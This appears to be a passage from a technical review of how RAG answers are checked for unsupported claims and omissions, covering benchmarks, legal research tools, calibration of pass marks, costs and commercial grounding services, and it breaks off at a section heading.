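The simple list was the best at ranking pairs but useless as a filter. Real notes don't include all 62 facts, so it flagged almost every note. The pipeline and the single prompt raised few false alarms, but even the single prompt missed almost two-thirds of the notes with an omission. This was partly because the note still stated the fact in full elsewhere in 57 of the 293 pairs. When the fact was completely gone, the single prompt caught 53% of the omissions.

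The methods that check a fixed list were weak on added or altered facts, scoring about 0.66, which makes sense because an invented statement isn't on the list. A service that uses such a method still needs a separate check for unsupported statements.

Having the list explains only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary judge scored 0.570 on omissions. Adding a list of facts to its prompt raised the score to 0.634, and asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.786. Without a list, giving the ordinary judge more room to reason raised its score to 0.670.

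On the same set, averaging the verdicts made omissions harder to detect. Each list had about 38 facts, so an omission lowered the average only slightly. Coverage averaged 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission. With false alarms held at 2.1%, failing notes whose average fell below a threshold caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. Using the same verdicts to fail any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%.

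Two things could have biased this study. The lead author works at Composo, which has its own judge in the test, although that judge did badly, scoring 0.518 on omissions. The researchers also built the test by listing the facts in each transcript, much as their pipeline does, which may favour the pipeline. But the simple list did at least as well on pairs, and its prompts had no text in common with the pipeline's.

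Another method tests whether an answer covers each key point by changing that point in the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) measures the probability a language model assigns to a summary given the original source, then replaces one fact in the source and measures again. If the refund policy said "gift cards excluded" instead of "sale items excluded", an answer that mentioned sale items should become much less probable, while the probability of an answer that mentioned no exclusions should change less.

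On 80 pairs of summaries, the method had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, depending on the model. The best alternative, an entailment model that read only the summary and the fact, scored 0.64. However, rewording the fact without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities. Subtracting that effect lowered the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.62, so much of the signal came from the wording.

### Nugget scoring at TREC

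Researchers have scored answers against lists of key points since 2003, when the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) introduced "nuggets". TREC is an annual evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. A nugget is a fact that an assessor can mark as present or absent in an answer. A good answer must include the "vital" nuggets, while "okay" nuggets are useful but not essential.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes how this process was automated with GPT-4o for TREC's 2024 RAG track. The model reads the relevant documents and lists up to 30 short facts, or nuggets. It then labels each one vital or okay, and the system keeps the top 20. The model also marks whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets with full support. In the coverage formula, vital nuggets have a weight of 1, okay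 nuggets have a weight of 0, and partial support counts as no support.

One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. In a sample of five nuggets, four were vital, including the fact that the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms. The answer fully supported two of the four and partly supported the one about firearms, so it would score 0.50 on this sample.

The researchers compared these automatic scores with scores from NIST's assessors for 45 sets of answers to 56 questions. They measured how well the two rankings of whole systems agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The rankings agreed closely, with a tau of 0.89, when the assessors had edited the nuggets and matched them to the answers. Tau was 0.73 when the assessors had written the nuggets from scratch and matched them.

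Agreement was much weaker on individual questions, with an average tau between 0.36 and 0.54. This result is more relevant to a live checker, which has to judge one answer to one question and can't average over many questions as a benchmark can.

When people edited the list of nuggets and GPT-4o only matched the nuggets to answers, the average tau on individual questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Editing took about an hour per question, compared with two and a half hours to write the nuggets from scratch. The questions were broad and had many relevant documents, so a shop could probably list the key points of its refund policy much faster.

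The 2025 track used longer questions with several parts. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) also measure how many parts an answer covers. A part counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. This is a reasonable measure of breadth but a poor test for missing exceptions. If "conditions for a refund" were one part, an answer that mentioned the receipt would cover it, even if it left out the exception for sale items.

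### Who decides what is key?

Some definitions of an omission are very broad. The judge prompt in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, counts missing caveats and alternative perspectives as omissions, whether or not a source document contains them. A RAG checker only has to consider the retrieved context, but it still has to decide which parts of it matter.

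Models and people differ on which facts they consider vital. On the same 20 TREC questions, GPT-4o labelled 70% of its nuggets vital, while NIST's assessors labelled 59% of theirs vital. Checking for less important facts can also make a check unusable. When Fox and colleagues' pipeline flagged notes for missing facts of medium importance as well as critical ones, it caught 59% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 36% of the complete notes.

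Written rules help models agree on how important a detail is. Without them, two models that graded the same medical details agreed little more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18. With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set. A doctor on the research team then graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, and gave the same grade on 14 and a grade one step away on the other six. For the shop, a rule might be that a point is essential if a customer could lose money by not knowing it.

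Even with agreed rules, the list can have gaps, and asking a model to review it may not reveal them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave models answer keys with either two wrong entries added or two correct ones removed. The largest model, Qwen2.5 72B, caught 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 37.5% of the missing ones. When nothing was missing, it still suggested more than five additions per key.

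Human-written answers can also be incomplete. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' reference notes with the transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger of the two collections, more than half of all discrepancies were missing facts.

### Omissions and retrieval failures

A check against the retrieved context can't detect missing information that the retriever failed to fetch. If the shop keeps its sale terms on a separate page and the retriever returns only "Refunds within 30 days with a receipt," the corrected answer covers everything in the context and gets a full score, but it still doesn't tell the customer the terms for the sale jacket.

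*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a reference answer, a complete and correct answer prepared in advance, to separate what the retriever missed from what the generator left out. A model splits the reference answer into claims and looks for each one in both the context and the generated answer. Claim recall is the share of these claims that the retriever found. Context utilization is the share of the retrieved claims that the generator included, which is the same as coverage with equal weights.

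If the reference answer contains the four key points about refunds, the corrected answer gets these scores:

| Measure | Exclusion in the context | Exclusion not retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Claim recall | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Context utilization | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Reference claims in the answer | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The customer gets the same incomplete answer whether the generator omits a retrieved point or the search fails to find it. In the first case, the generator can add the point from the context it already has, but a retrieval failure needs another search.

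Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions. With the better retriever and GPT-4, the retriever fetched 83.5% of the claims that an answer needed (claim recall), and GPT-4 used 60.4% of the needed claims it received (context utilization). Of every 100 needed claims, the retriever therefore missed about 17, and GPT-4 left out roughly 33 that it had received. Leaving out retrieved information was the larger problem, though these are estimates from averages and the generators are old. In a separate test, telling the generators to make fuller use of the context raised utilization from 59.2% to 63.7%, but they also repeated more incorrect material from it.

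The RAGChecker scores matched human judgments of completeness fairly well. Across 280 pairs of answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.61 with annotators' preferences, compared with 0.72 between two annotators.

A live service usually has no reference answer to a new question. For common questions, it can prepare lists of key points from its full set of documents, so the lists would include the sale terms even if the retriever missed them. For other questions, the checker could run a wider search than the generator did. In one of Ru and colleagues' tests, retrieving 20 passages instead of five raised claim recall from 61.5% to 77.6%. A wider search would therefore reveal some retrieval failures, but in that test it still missed more than a fifth of the needed claims.

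## Does passing the check mean the answer is true?

A pass means only that the context supports the answer, so the answer can still be false if the context is. Suppose the online shop cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 last month, but the retriever still returns the old line, "Refunds within 30 days with a receipt; sale items excluded." Suppose also that the shop really does pay refunds within five working days, which that line doesn't mention. An answer could then include any of these statements:

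| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the context | "You need a receipt." | "You have 30 days." |
| Not supported by the context | "We pay refunds within five working days." | "You have 60 days." |

A perfect checker passes the top row and flags the bottom row. Its judgments about support are all correct, but it still passes a wrong deadline that will cause some customers to miss their refund, and it flags a true statement about payment.

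### Wrong, outdated and planted sources

Sources can be wrong for reasons other than age. An employee might type "300 days" by mistake. If the assistant also searches customer reviews, anyone could plant a review claiming that the shop refunds sale items for a year. An answer that accurately repeats any of these false statements passes the check. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists stale, incomplete and adversarial documents among the reasons retrieval doesn't guarantee a sound basis for an answer. Text inside retrieved documents can also affect a judge's verdict.

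Training or prompting the generator to follow its context more closely can make this problem worse. According to *FaithfulRAG* (2025), earlier methods of this kind reduced errors from the model's stored knowledge but made the model more likely to accept flawed contexts blindly.

A document that is still valid can also contain outdated information. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer in which Lexis+ AI, a legal research assistant, applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which was still good law but described the *Casey* standard. A check against *Reynolds* would probably pass this answer. Another tool, Ask Practical Law AI, made the same mistake, but all three articles it cited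 discussed the reversal of *Casey*, so a check against those articles should catch it.

### HalluDetect and the problem of background knowledge

Conversely, a strict check flags true statements that the context doesn't contain, like those labelled "benign" in FaithBench. It flags the correct payment time along with any invented one. A looser rule, such as the one in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), passes both, because it counts background information as correct unless the search results contradict it.

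Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025), in *HalluDetect*, call this trade-off the "Domain Reliance Paradox". They were working on a chatbot for Indian consumer law, which helps people with complaints about banks, phone companies and other services. Checking its answers strictly against the retrieved documents flagged legitimate general knowledge, while relying less on the documents risked letting real errors through. Their detector, HalluDetect, uses a prompted model in four steps:

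1. It retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot did, in case the first search missed some support.
2. It summarises the earlier conversation, because the user may have supplied some of the facts.
3. It lists statements in the answer that seem contradicted or unsupported, with a reason for each.
4. It grades each one from 1 to 5 for severity and drops those below 4.

In one conversation, a user asked about consumer courts in the state of Tripura. The third step listed the location of a state commission, two phone numbers and a closing offer of further help. The fourth step graded the location 4, the phone numbers 5 and the offer 1, so only the offer was dropped.

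The severity grade reflects how much harm a statement could do if it were wrong, not whether it is wrong. The retrieved documents contained neither the commission nor its phone numbers, so HalluDetect would flag both even if they were correct.

The researchers tested it on 115 conversations between legal experts and a basic version of the chatbot, with an average of about four hallucinations per conversation:

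| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% | 46.5% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% | 43.5% |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 80.6% | 65.1% |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% | 68.9% |

LettuceDetect and HHEM found nearly every hallucination, but about 70% of their flags were wrong. They often flagged suggestions, questions to the user and common-sense remarks. The same detectors missed most of the faulty answers in RAGTruth++, so a detector's strictness can depend heavily on the kind of text it checks.

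HalluDetect raised far fewer false alarms, though almost half of its flags were wrong. The comparison may also favour it, because the annotators used HalluDetect's output when they labelled the conversations. In one case, it wrongly flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier. In another, it missed a wrong address, found nowhere in the documents, for an Air India office in Bangalore. Anaokar and colleagues suggest such misses can happen when the detector relies on its own stored knowledge.

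They also used HalluDetect to compare five chatbot designs in simulated conversations. The basic design averaged 0.82 flagged statements per turn, and the best one, which split the work among several specialised prompts, averaged 0.42. Both figures probably overstate the number of hallucinations, because many flags were wrong in the earlier test.

### Scoring checkers by whether the answer was correct

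Most tests of checkers use labels for support. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, instead measured how well five methods identified incorrect answers, on the grounds that correctness is what matters to users. Two were the trained detectors Lynx and HHEM. The others were:

- a GPT-4o mini judge that rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5
- Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade answers against written criteria
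- the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), which combines a model's assessment of an answer, the consistency of repeated answers and token probabilities, and which also ran on GPT-4o mini

The table shows which methods had the highest AUROC in each of six applications:

| Application | Task | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Complex questions about financial reports | TLM and the judge |
| FinanceBench | Simpler questions about company filings | TLM and the judge |
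| ELI5 | Simplified explanations | Prometheus and TLM, though neither did very well |
| PubmedQA | Questions about medical abstracts | Prometheus and TLM |
| CovidQA | Questions about COVID-19 research | TLM, then Prometheus and the judge |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic from Wikipedia passages | TLM, then the judge |

Some methods did little better than chance on some datasets. One FinQA question asks for the yearly interest on $329.9 million of debt at 6.2%. The answer, about $20.5 million, follows from the report but needn't appear in it, so the checker has to multiply. Sardana suggests that the specially trained models may not have understood such questions as well as GPT-4o mini did.

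In Sardana and Mueller's *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), TLM was among the best methods in all six applications. However, TLM is a product of Cleanlab, which also published the study on its website. The code is public, so others can repeat the comparison. Lynx has results for only two applications because its training data included the other four.

These results also don't show how well the methods handle bad sources. In most of these applications, the correct answer is the one that follows from the supplied document, so checking for support is largely the same as checking for correctness.

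### Legal research tools that cite their sources

An answer can link to a real document and still be wrong. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI, its legal research tool. When Magesh and colleagues asked the tool about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case that a different judge had decided.

For the main study, in spring 2024, the researchers put 202 questions to three commercial tools. They registered the questions in advance so that they couldn't pick ones the tools got wrong, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as faulty if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but had no citations.

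| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% |

All three made fewer errors than GPT-4 working without documents. The questions were deliberately hard, so these results don't estimate the error rate in everyday use.

The researchers also compared the faulty answers with the retrieved documents to work out what had gone wrong. An answer could have more than one cause:

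| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source didn't apply (wrong court or overruled, for example) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly from its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Checking an answer against its context works best for catching reasoning errors. For example, Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court had decided, and a checker with the relevant passage could catch that. The check is much less likely to catch a faithful summary of a case that doesn't apply, so it would probably have helped Westlaw's tool more than Lexis+ AI.

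### Later measurements

The tools have changed since 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study predates Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August.

Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research tested three specialised legal products and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each one came from. The legal products were accurate on 78% to 81% of the questions they answered, and ChatGPT on 80%. All four scored higher overall than a group of lawyers working without generative AI.

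The graders scored citation quality separately. The legal products averaged six points more than ChatGPT on citations but were no more accurate. ChatGPT did better on citations only for questions that needed the latest information, perhaps because it searched the web while legal products often search only their own databases.

Legal IT Insider reported in *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* that the market leaders were absent, so these results can't show whether the tools from the 2024 study have improved. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer.

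*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) covers eight systems built for research, tested on questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim, depending on the system and the area of law. The best system overall used GPT-5 and had rates of 8% on the civil code and 20% on data protection.

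It is hard to tell how many of those claims were false rather than merely unsupported. On the civil code, the same GPT-5 system has a rate of 17% for contradicted claims alone, twice its rate for contradicted and unsupported claims combined, so the two figures can't come from the same verdicts.

Court records show that these errors still reach judges, though they don't give an error rate. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support. Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'* (2026) reports that in April 2026, a US appeals court removed a lawyer from a case after he used CoCounsel to prepare briefs that included quotations not found in any legal authority.

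### Checking the sources as well

The most direct remedy is to control what the retriever can return. The shop could give every policy page a start and end date, delete replaced pages and keep customer reviews out of the collection. This would remove the old 30-day limit and the planted review, but not a typing mistake on the current page.

Labels on whole documents are also too coarse for some fields. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether an authority supports a claim depends on factors including the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the case. Lexis+ AI's list of citations showed a positive status symbol for *Reynolds*, which was correct for the case itself but didn't warn that the standard described in the case was outdated.

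A filter can even hide the evidence of an error. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag, so readers didn't see the citation that would have exposed the error.

Searching again for each unsupported claim can find support for true claims that the first set of passages didn't cover. If the shop has a separate page on payment times, a search for "refunds within five working days" should find it, and the claim can pass. But a second search of the same collection can return the same outdated policy. Searching with the wording of a false claim may also favour pages that repeat the error. *FAITH* (2026), which uses retrieved passages to correct a model's answers, describes a case where misleading passages led to a wrong final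 answer.

A second corpus can catch errors that the first one contains or can't reveal. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing this. For the shop, the second source might be the settings in the system that approves refunds. If that system rejects requests after 14 days, the old policy page must be wrong.

Confirming that a case exists is easier than confirming that it supports a particular claim. Demir tested the harder task with passages from court opinions that cite an earlier case. Each model had to choose which of five options described what the earlier case had decided, or answer that none was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir had replaced the correct option with a similar one from another case. Six general language models still picked one of the five wrong options in 38% to 86% of those passages.

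The most cautious model in the test, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But it also answered "none" for 26% of the passages that did have a correct option, compared with less than 8% for each of the general models. Accepting the best general model's answer only when one of these probability models agreed halved the number of wrong citations, but meant sending more passages to a person.

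A second corpus helps only if its errors are independent of the first one's. If the shop's help centre and printed leaflets came from the same old policy, both will list 30 days. Someone also has to decide in advance which source takes priority when they disagree. Many private documents, such as a company's internal policies, may have no second source.

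## How is the pass mark set, and what does checking cost?

The right pass mark depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the online shop sends every flagged answer to an employee, who spends $2 worth of time on it and fixes any error. An unsupported answer that reaches the customer costs the shop $20 on average. A false alarm then wastes $2, while a miss costs $18 because the shop loses $20 but saves the $2 review.

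Let *p* be the probability that an answer contains an unsupported statement. Passing the answer has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_alarm. Flagging is cheaper when:

*p* > C_alarm ÷ (C_alarm + C_miss)

For the shop, this is 2 ÷ (2 + 18), or 0.10. The shop should review any answer with more than a 10% chance of being unsupported, even though most answers near that mark will be fine. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the mark is 0.50. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm for a clinic, the mark is 0.01. Some checkers instead score how likely an answer is to be supported, and for those the shop's pass mark would be 0.90.

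### Testing whether scores are probabilities

The rule works only if the checker is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the answers scoring 0.10 are unsupported. Many checkers, including the prompted judge in *HalluScan*, are not calibrated.

To test calibration, people label a sample of the service's own answers and sort them into groups by score. They then compare each group's average score with the share of its answers that were unsupported. Here is an invented sample of 400 answers:

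| Suspicion score | Average score | Answers | Unsupported | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30 | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.92 | 30 | 18 | 60% |

This checker ranks answers well, but its scores overstate the risk. The average gap between score and actual error rate, weighted by group size, is 0.14. If the shop took the scores at face value, it would flag the whole second group, spending $94 on reviews of 47 sound answers to avoid three misses worth $54. The actual error rate first exceeds 10% in the third group, so the shop should flag scores above 0.4. But with only three errors in 50 answers, the true rate in the second group could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

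The shop can correct the scores by replacing each one with its group's actual share, or by fitting a smooth curve to the labelled answers. It can also skip probabilities altogether and add up what the mistakes in the sample would cost at each pass mark:

| Flag scores above | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 114 | 5 | $318 |
| 0.4 | 67 | 8 | $278 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 14 | $318 |
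| 0.8 | 12 | 23 | $438 |

This gives the same pass mark, 0.4, and would work even if only the order of the scores were meaningful. The shop needs a second sample to estimate the cost in live use fairly, because it chose the pass mark to suit the first.

### When bad answers are rare

Both methods assume that live answers are unsupported about as often as those in the sample. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers when the checker has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate:

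| | 35% unsupported | 5% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers flagged | 280 | 40 |
| False alarms | 65 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 30% |
| Misses | 70 | 10 |
| Share of passed answers that are bad | 11% | 1% |

With the better generator, most flags are wrong, so reviewers may start to ignore them even though the checker is no worse than before.

The same score also now means a different probability. Suppose a score of 0.50 accurately meant a 50% chance that an answer was bad when 35% of answers were bad, and now only 5% are. The old odds were 1 to 1. Multiplying them by (5/95) ÷ (35/65) gives the new odds, a probability of about 9%. The shop should now pass an answer it would previously have flagged. This correction assumes that the new generator's errors are as easy to detect as the old one's, and they may well be harder.

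Published precision figures need the same adjustment. OpenAI's guide to its hallucination check reports 81% precision at 90% recall for GPT-5 mini on 300 statements about company filings, half of them unsupported. If only 5% had been unsupported, precision would have been about 19%. Real rates vary widely. Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tested seven models on healthcare professionals' questions about drugs and reports hallucinations in 24% to 65% of answers.

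### How false alarms add up in long answers

If a service rejects an answer whenever any claim fails, even a checker that rarely flags supported claims can cause it to reject many sound answers. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent. The service would then reject 40% of sound answers with ten claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% of those with 20. To keep the rejection rate for sound ten-claim answers at 10%, the checker could wrongly flag only about 1% of supported claims.

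The checker's mistakes usually cluster, because one confusing passage can cause several false alarms in the same answer. The share of sound answers rejected is therefore lower than 40%, and it would be 5% if the checker always flagged either all ten claims or none.

Compounding also makes recall look higher than it is. Suppose one of the ten claims is unsupported and the checker has an 80% chance of flagging it. The whole answer has an 87% chance of failing, because the checker sometimes misses the unsupported claim but wrongly flags another. In those cases, repairing the flagged claim leaves the real error in place.

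### The commercial services

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell grounding checks, meaning checks that an answer follows from supplied sources. Their scores and settings aren't interchangeable.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Grounding score and relevance score | True or false, with the unsupported text and its share of the answer | Support score, with citations for each sentence |
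| Setting | Minimum for each score, from 0 to 0.99 | No threshold among the request fields | Citation threshold, 0.6 by default |
| Longest answer | 5,000 characters | 7,500 characters | 4,096 words and full stops |
| Most source text | 100,000 characters | 55,000 characters | 200 passages of 10,000 characters |

Amazon's service blocks an answer if either score is below its minimum, according to Amazon's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. The relevance score measures whether the answer addresses the question, but it doesn't check for omissions, since one relevant part is enough for the whole answer to count as relevant. Developers can also set the service to report scores without blocking answers, which is a convenient way to collect a sample for labelling.

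The service has two tiers. Classic, the default, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. "You can't return that jacket, it was in the sale" might score badly against the refund policy. Standard is for answers that include reasoning or conversation, and it scores differently worded versions of the same answer more consistently. Standard may process requests in a different region, which could matter for private documents.

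For those uses of Standard, AWS suggests starting with a pass mark of 0.7 and advises retesting it after any change of tier. A developer can change tier by accident, because an update that leaves out the tier setting returns the service to Classic.

Microsoft's check was still in preview in late 2025 and works only with English, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. Microsoft built it on a language model fine-tuned for entailment. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that returns only a verdict and a slower one that also explains what it flags. In the 2024 preview, customers using the slower mode had to supply a GPT-4o model and pay for its use, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*. The default task was summarisation, so a RAG service had to change the setting to question answering.

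The overall score in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* is roughly the share of claims that are supported, and the service treats each sentence as one claim. One example answer correctly states that James Cameron directed *Titanic*, then names Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as its stars. It scores 0.54 because the second sentence is partly wrong, which makes the whole sentence count as unsupported. A ten-sentence answer with one wrong sentence could score about 0.9. The default threshold of 0.6 applies to citations and is not a pass mark for the answer, so a strict service should turn on the separate scores for each claim.

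OpenAI's check prompts a language model to act as a judge and search a store of documents for evidence. Its suggested threshold is also 0.7, but its score is the judge's confidence that the text is wrong. Raising the threshold therefore lets more answers through, whereas raising Amazon's blocks more. If the judge returns garbled output, the check reports an error but doesn't flag the answer, so software that reads only the verdict will treat the answer as having passed.

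Microsoft's service had a silent failure of this kind in 2025. J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, reported that the check stopped detecting an unsupported text once the text reached 751 characters, although the documented limit was 7,500. Microsoft staff confirmed the bug. A test on a few long answers with known errors would have revealed the bug.

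The big companies' guides give no accuracy figures for these three services. Blue Guardrails measured 62.3% accuracy for Amazon's check on its drug questions, where passing every answer would have scored about 55%. When testing Microsoft's check, Blue Guardrails had to leave out 39% of the answers because their sources were too long. The company sells a competing checker, which scored 94.4% in the same test.

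### Time and price

Small detectors usually take well under a second. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* lists response times of 0.55 for HHEM, 0.69 for MiniCheck and 4.27 for the company's own check, which uses a large language model. It gives these times in milliseconds, but seconds is much more plausible. Google says its service takes less than half a second.

Judges that search for their own evidence are much slower. OpenAI reports these times, including the search:

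| Judge | Median | Slowest 5% take at least | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7 seconds | 43 seconds | 0.876 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 seconds | 33 seconds | 0.870 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 seconds | 59 seconds | 0.934 |
| GPT-5 | 34 seconds | Almost 9 minutes | 0.854 |

The slowest judge was also the least accurate. Leaving out the written explanation cut the median time by 40% on average without reducing accuracy. These models are from 2025. A judge that already has the context should be faster because it doesn't need to search.

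A single check costs little. Anulum, which develops a small detector called Director-AI, paid between $0.07 (GPT-4o mini) and $1.40 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) per 1,000 calls to judge examples from AggreFact, a set of summaries. At the higher rate, the shop could run about 1,400 checks for the price of one $2 review. Anulum lists its own detector at $0, excluding hardware. Longer contexts cost more, and checking ten claims in separate calls can cost about ten times as much as one call.

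### A cheap detector before an expensive judge

A two-step arrangement runs a small detector on every answer and sends only the doubtful ones to a large judge. The average price per answer is:

detector price + (share sent to the judge × judge price)

Suppose the shop has 10,000 answers, of which 500 are bad. The detector costs $0.05 per 1,000 answers and sends on 90% of the bad answers and 20% of the sound ones, or 2,350 in all. The judge costs $1.40 per 1,000, catches 80% of the bad answers it sees and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. If the two checkers' mistakes are independent, the results are:

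| | Judge alone | Detector, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Price of checking | $14.00 | $3.79 |
| Bad answers caught | 400 | 360 |
| False alarms | 950 | 190 |
| Cost of mistakes | $3,700 | $2,900 |

The two-step check saves about $10 in computing and $800 in mistakes. The $800 saving depends entirely on the assumption that the detector and the judge make their errors independently. The detector sends on the sound answers that look suspicious, and the judge may wrongly flag these same answers. In the worst case, all 950 false alarms remain, and mistakes cost $4,420, which is more than with the judge alone. The shop can test the assumption by running both checkers on its labelled sample.

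Speed may be a better reason for the arrangement. If the detector takes half a second and the judge takes seven seconds, more than three-quarters of customers would wait half a second, and the rest would wait about seven and a half seconds.

The judge can't recover the 50 bad answers that the detector passed, so even a perfect judge would leave this system with 90% recall. The detector's misses are also systematic. If it is poor at detecting changed numbers, it will pass "60 days" with high confidence, and that answer will never reach the judge. Some setups also let the detector reject the most suspicious answers outright, so its false alarms among those answers are final too.

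Having the judge check a random sample of the answers the detector passed can show how often this happens, but the sample has to be large. Only 50 of those 7,650 answers are bad, so a sample of 300 would contain about two bad ones.

### Streaming

Many assistants stream their answers, showing the text as the generator produces it. A check on the complete answer would finish after the customer had read it, so developers have to either hold the answer back until the check is done or let customers read it unchecked.

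AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options. By default, the service holds each piece of text until it has been checked. In asynchronous mode, it shows the text at once, checks it in the background and blocks whatever comes after a detected fault. OpenAI's software also waits for all checks by default, and its *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that with streaming on, faulty text may appear briefly before the check stops it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* recommends its asynchronous option only for applications that can remove text already on the screen, but a customer may read "60 days" and close the window before the text is removed.

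Checking an answer in small pieces shortens the delay but gives the checker less text to judge at a time. Amazon's agents apply their checks every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations*. In the refund answer, the first 50 characters end partway through "paid within five working days", so the checker would have to judge that promise before it was complete. A 5,000-character answer would also need about 100 checks. An answer counts as relevant if any piece of it is relevant, so the service can mark an answer as irrelevant only after sending all of it.

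For a support check, holding back each sentence until the detector has checked it is a reasonable compromise. The detector would usually have a complete statement to compare with the context, and if each check takes half a second, the customer would hardly notice the delay. An omission check still has to wait for the end of the answer, since the next sentence might mention the receipt.

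## What should be done with an answer that fails?

The service can warn the reader, repair the faulty claims, write a new answer, search for more evidence or decline to answer. The best choice depends mostly on the fault. For the answer "You can get a refund within 60 days, paid within five working days", the options would work like this:

| Action | Result | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
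| Warn the reader | The same answer, with both errors marked | Readers who can check the source | The errors still reach the reader |
| Delete the claim | "You can get a refund." | Baseless additions | Can create an omission |
| Replace it with source text | "Refunds within 30 days with a receipt; sale items excluded." | Contradictions | Can be awkward or off the point |
| Rewrite it | "You can get a refund within 30 days." | Contradictions, partly correct claims, omissions | Can add a new error |
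| Regenerate the answer | A new answer | Answers with faults throughout | Can lose correct parts |
| Retrieve again | An answer based on more pages | True claims without support, omissions caused by the search | Slower, and may find nothing |
| Decline to answer | "I couldn't find this in our policy." | Questions the documents can't answer | Loses correct parts |

The two errors in this answer need different treatment. The system can use the policy to correct the deadline, but it should delete the payment promise or look for another page that supports it.

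Deleting text can't repair an omission. If the answer leaves out sale items, the checker should name the missing point and have the generator add it, because a verdict of "incomplete" doesn't identify what is missing. Most experiments on repair deal with false or unsupported statements, so there is much less evidence on how well models add missing ones.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

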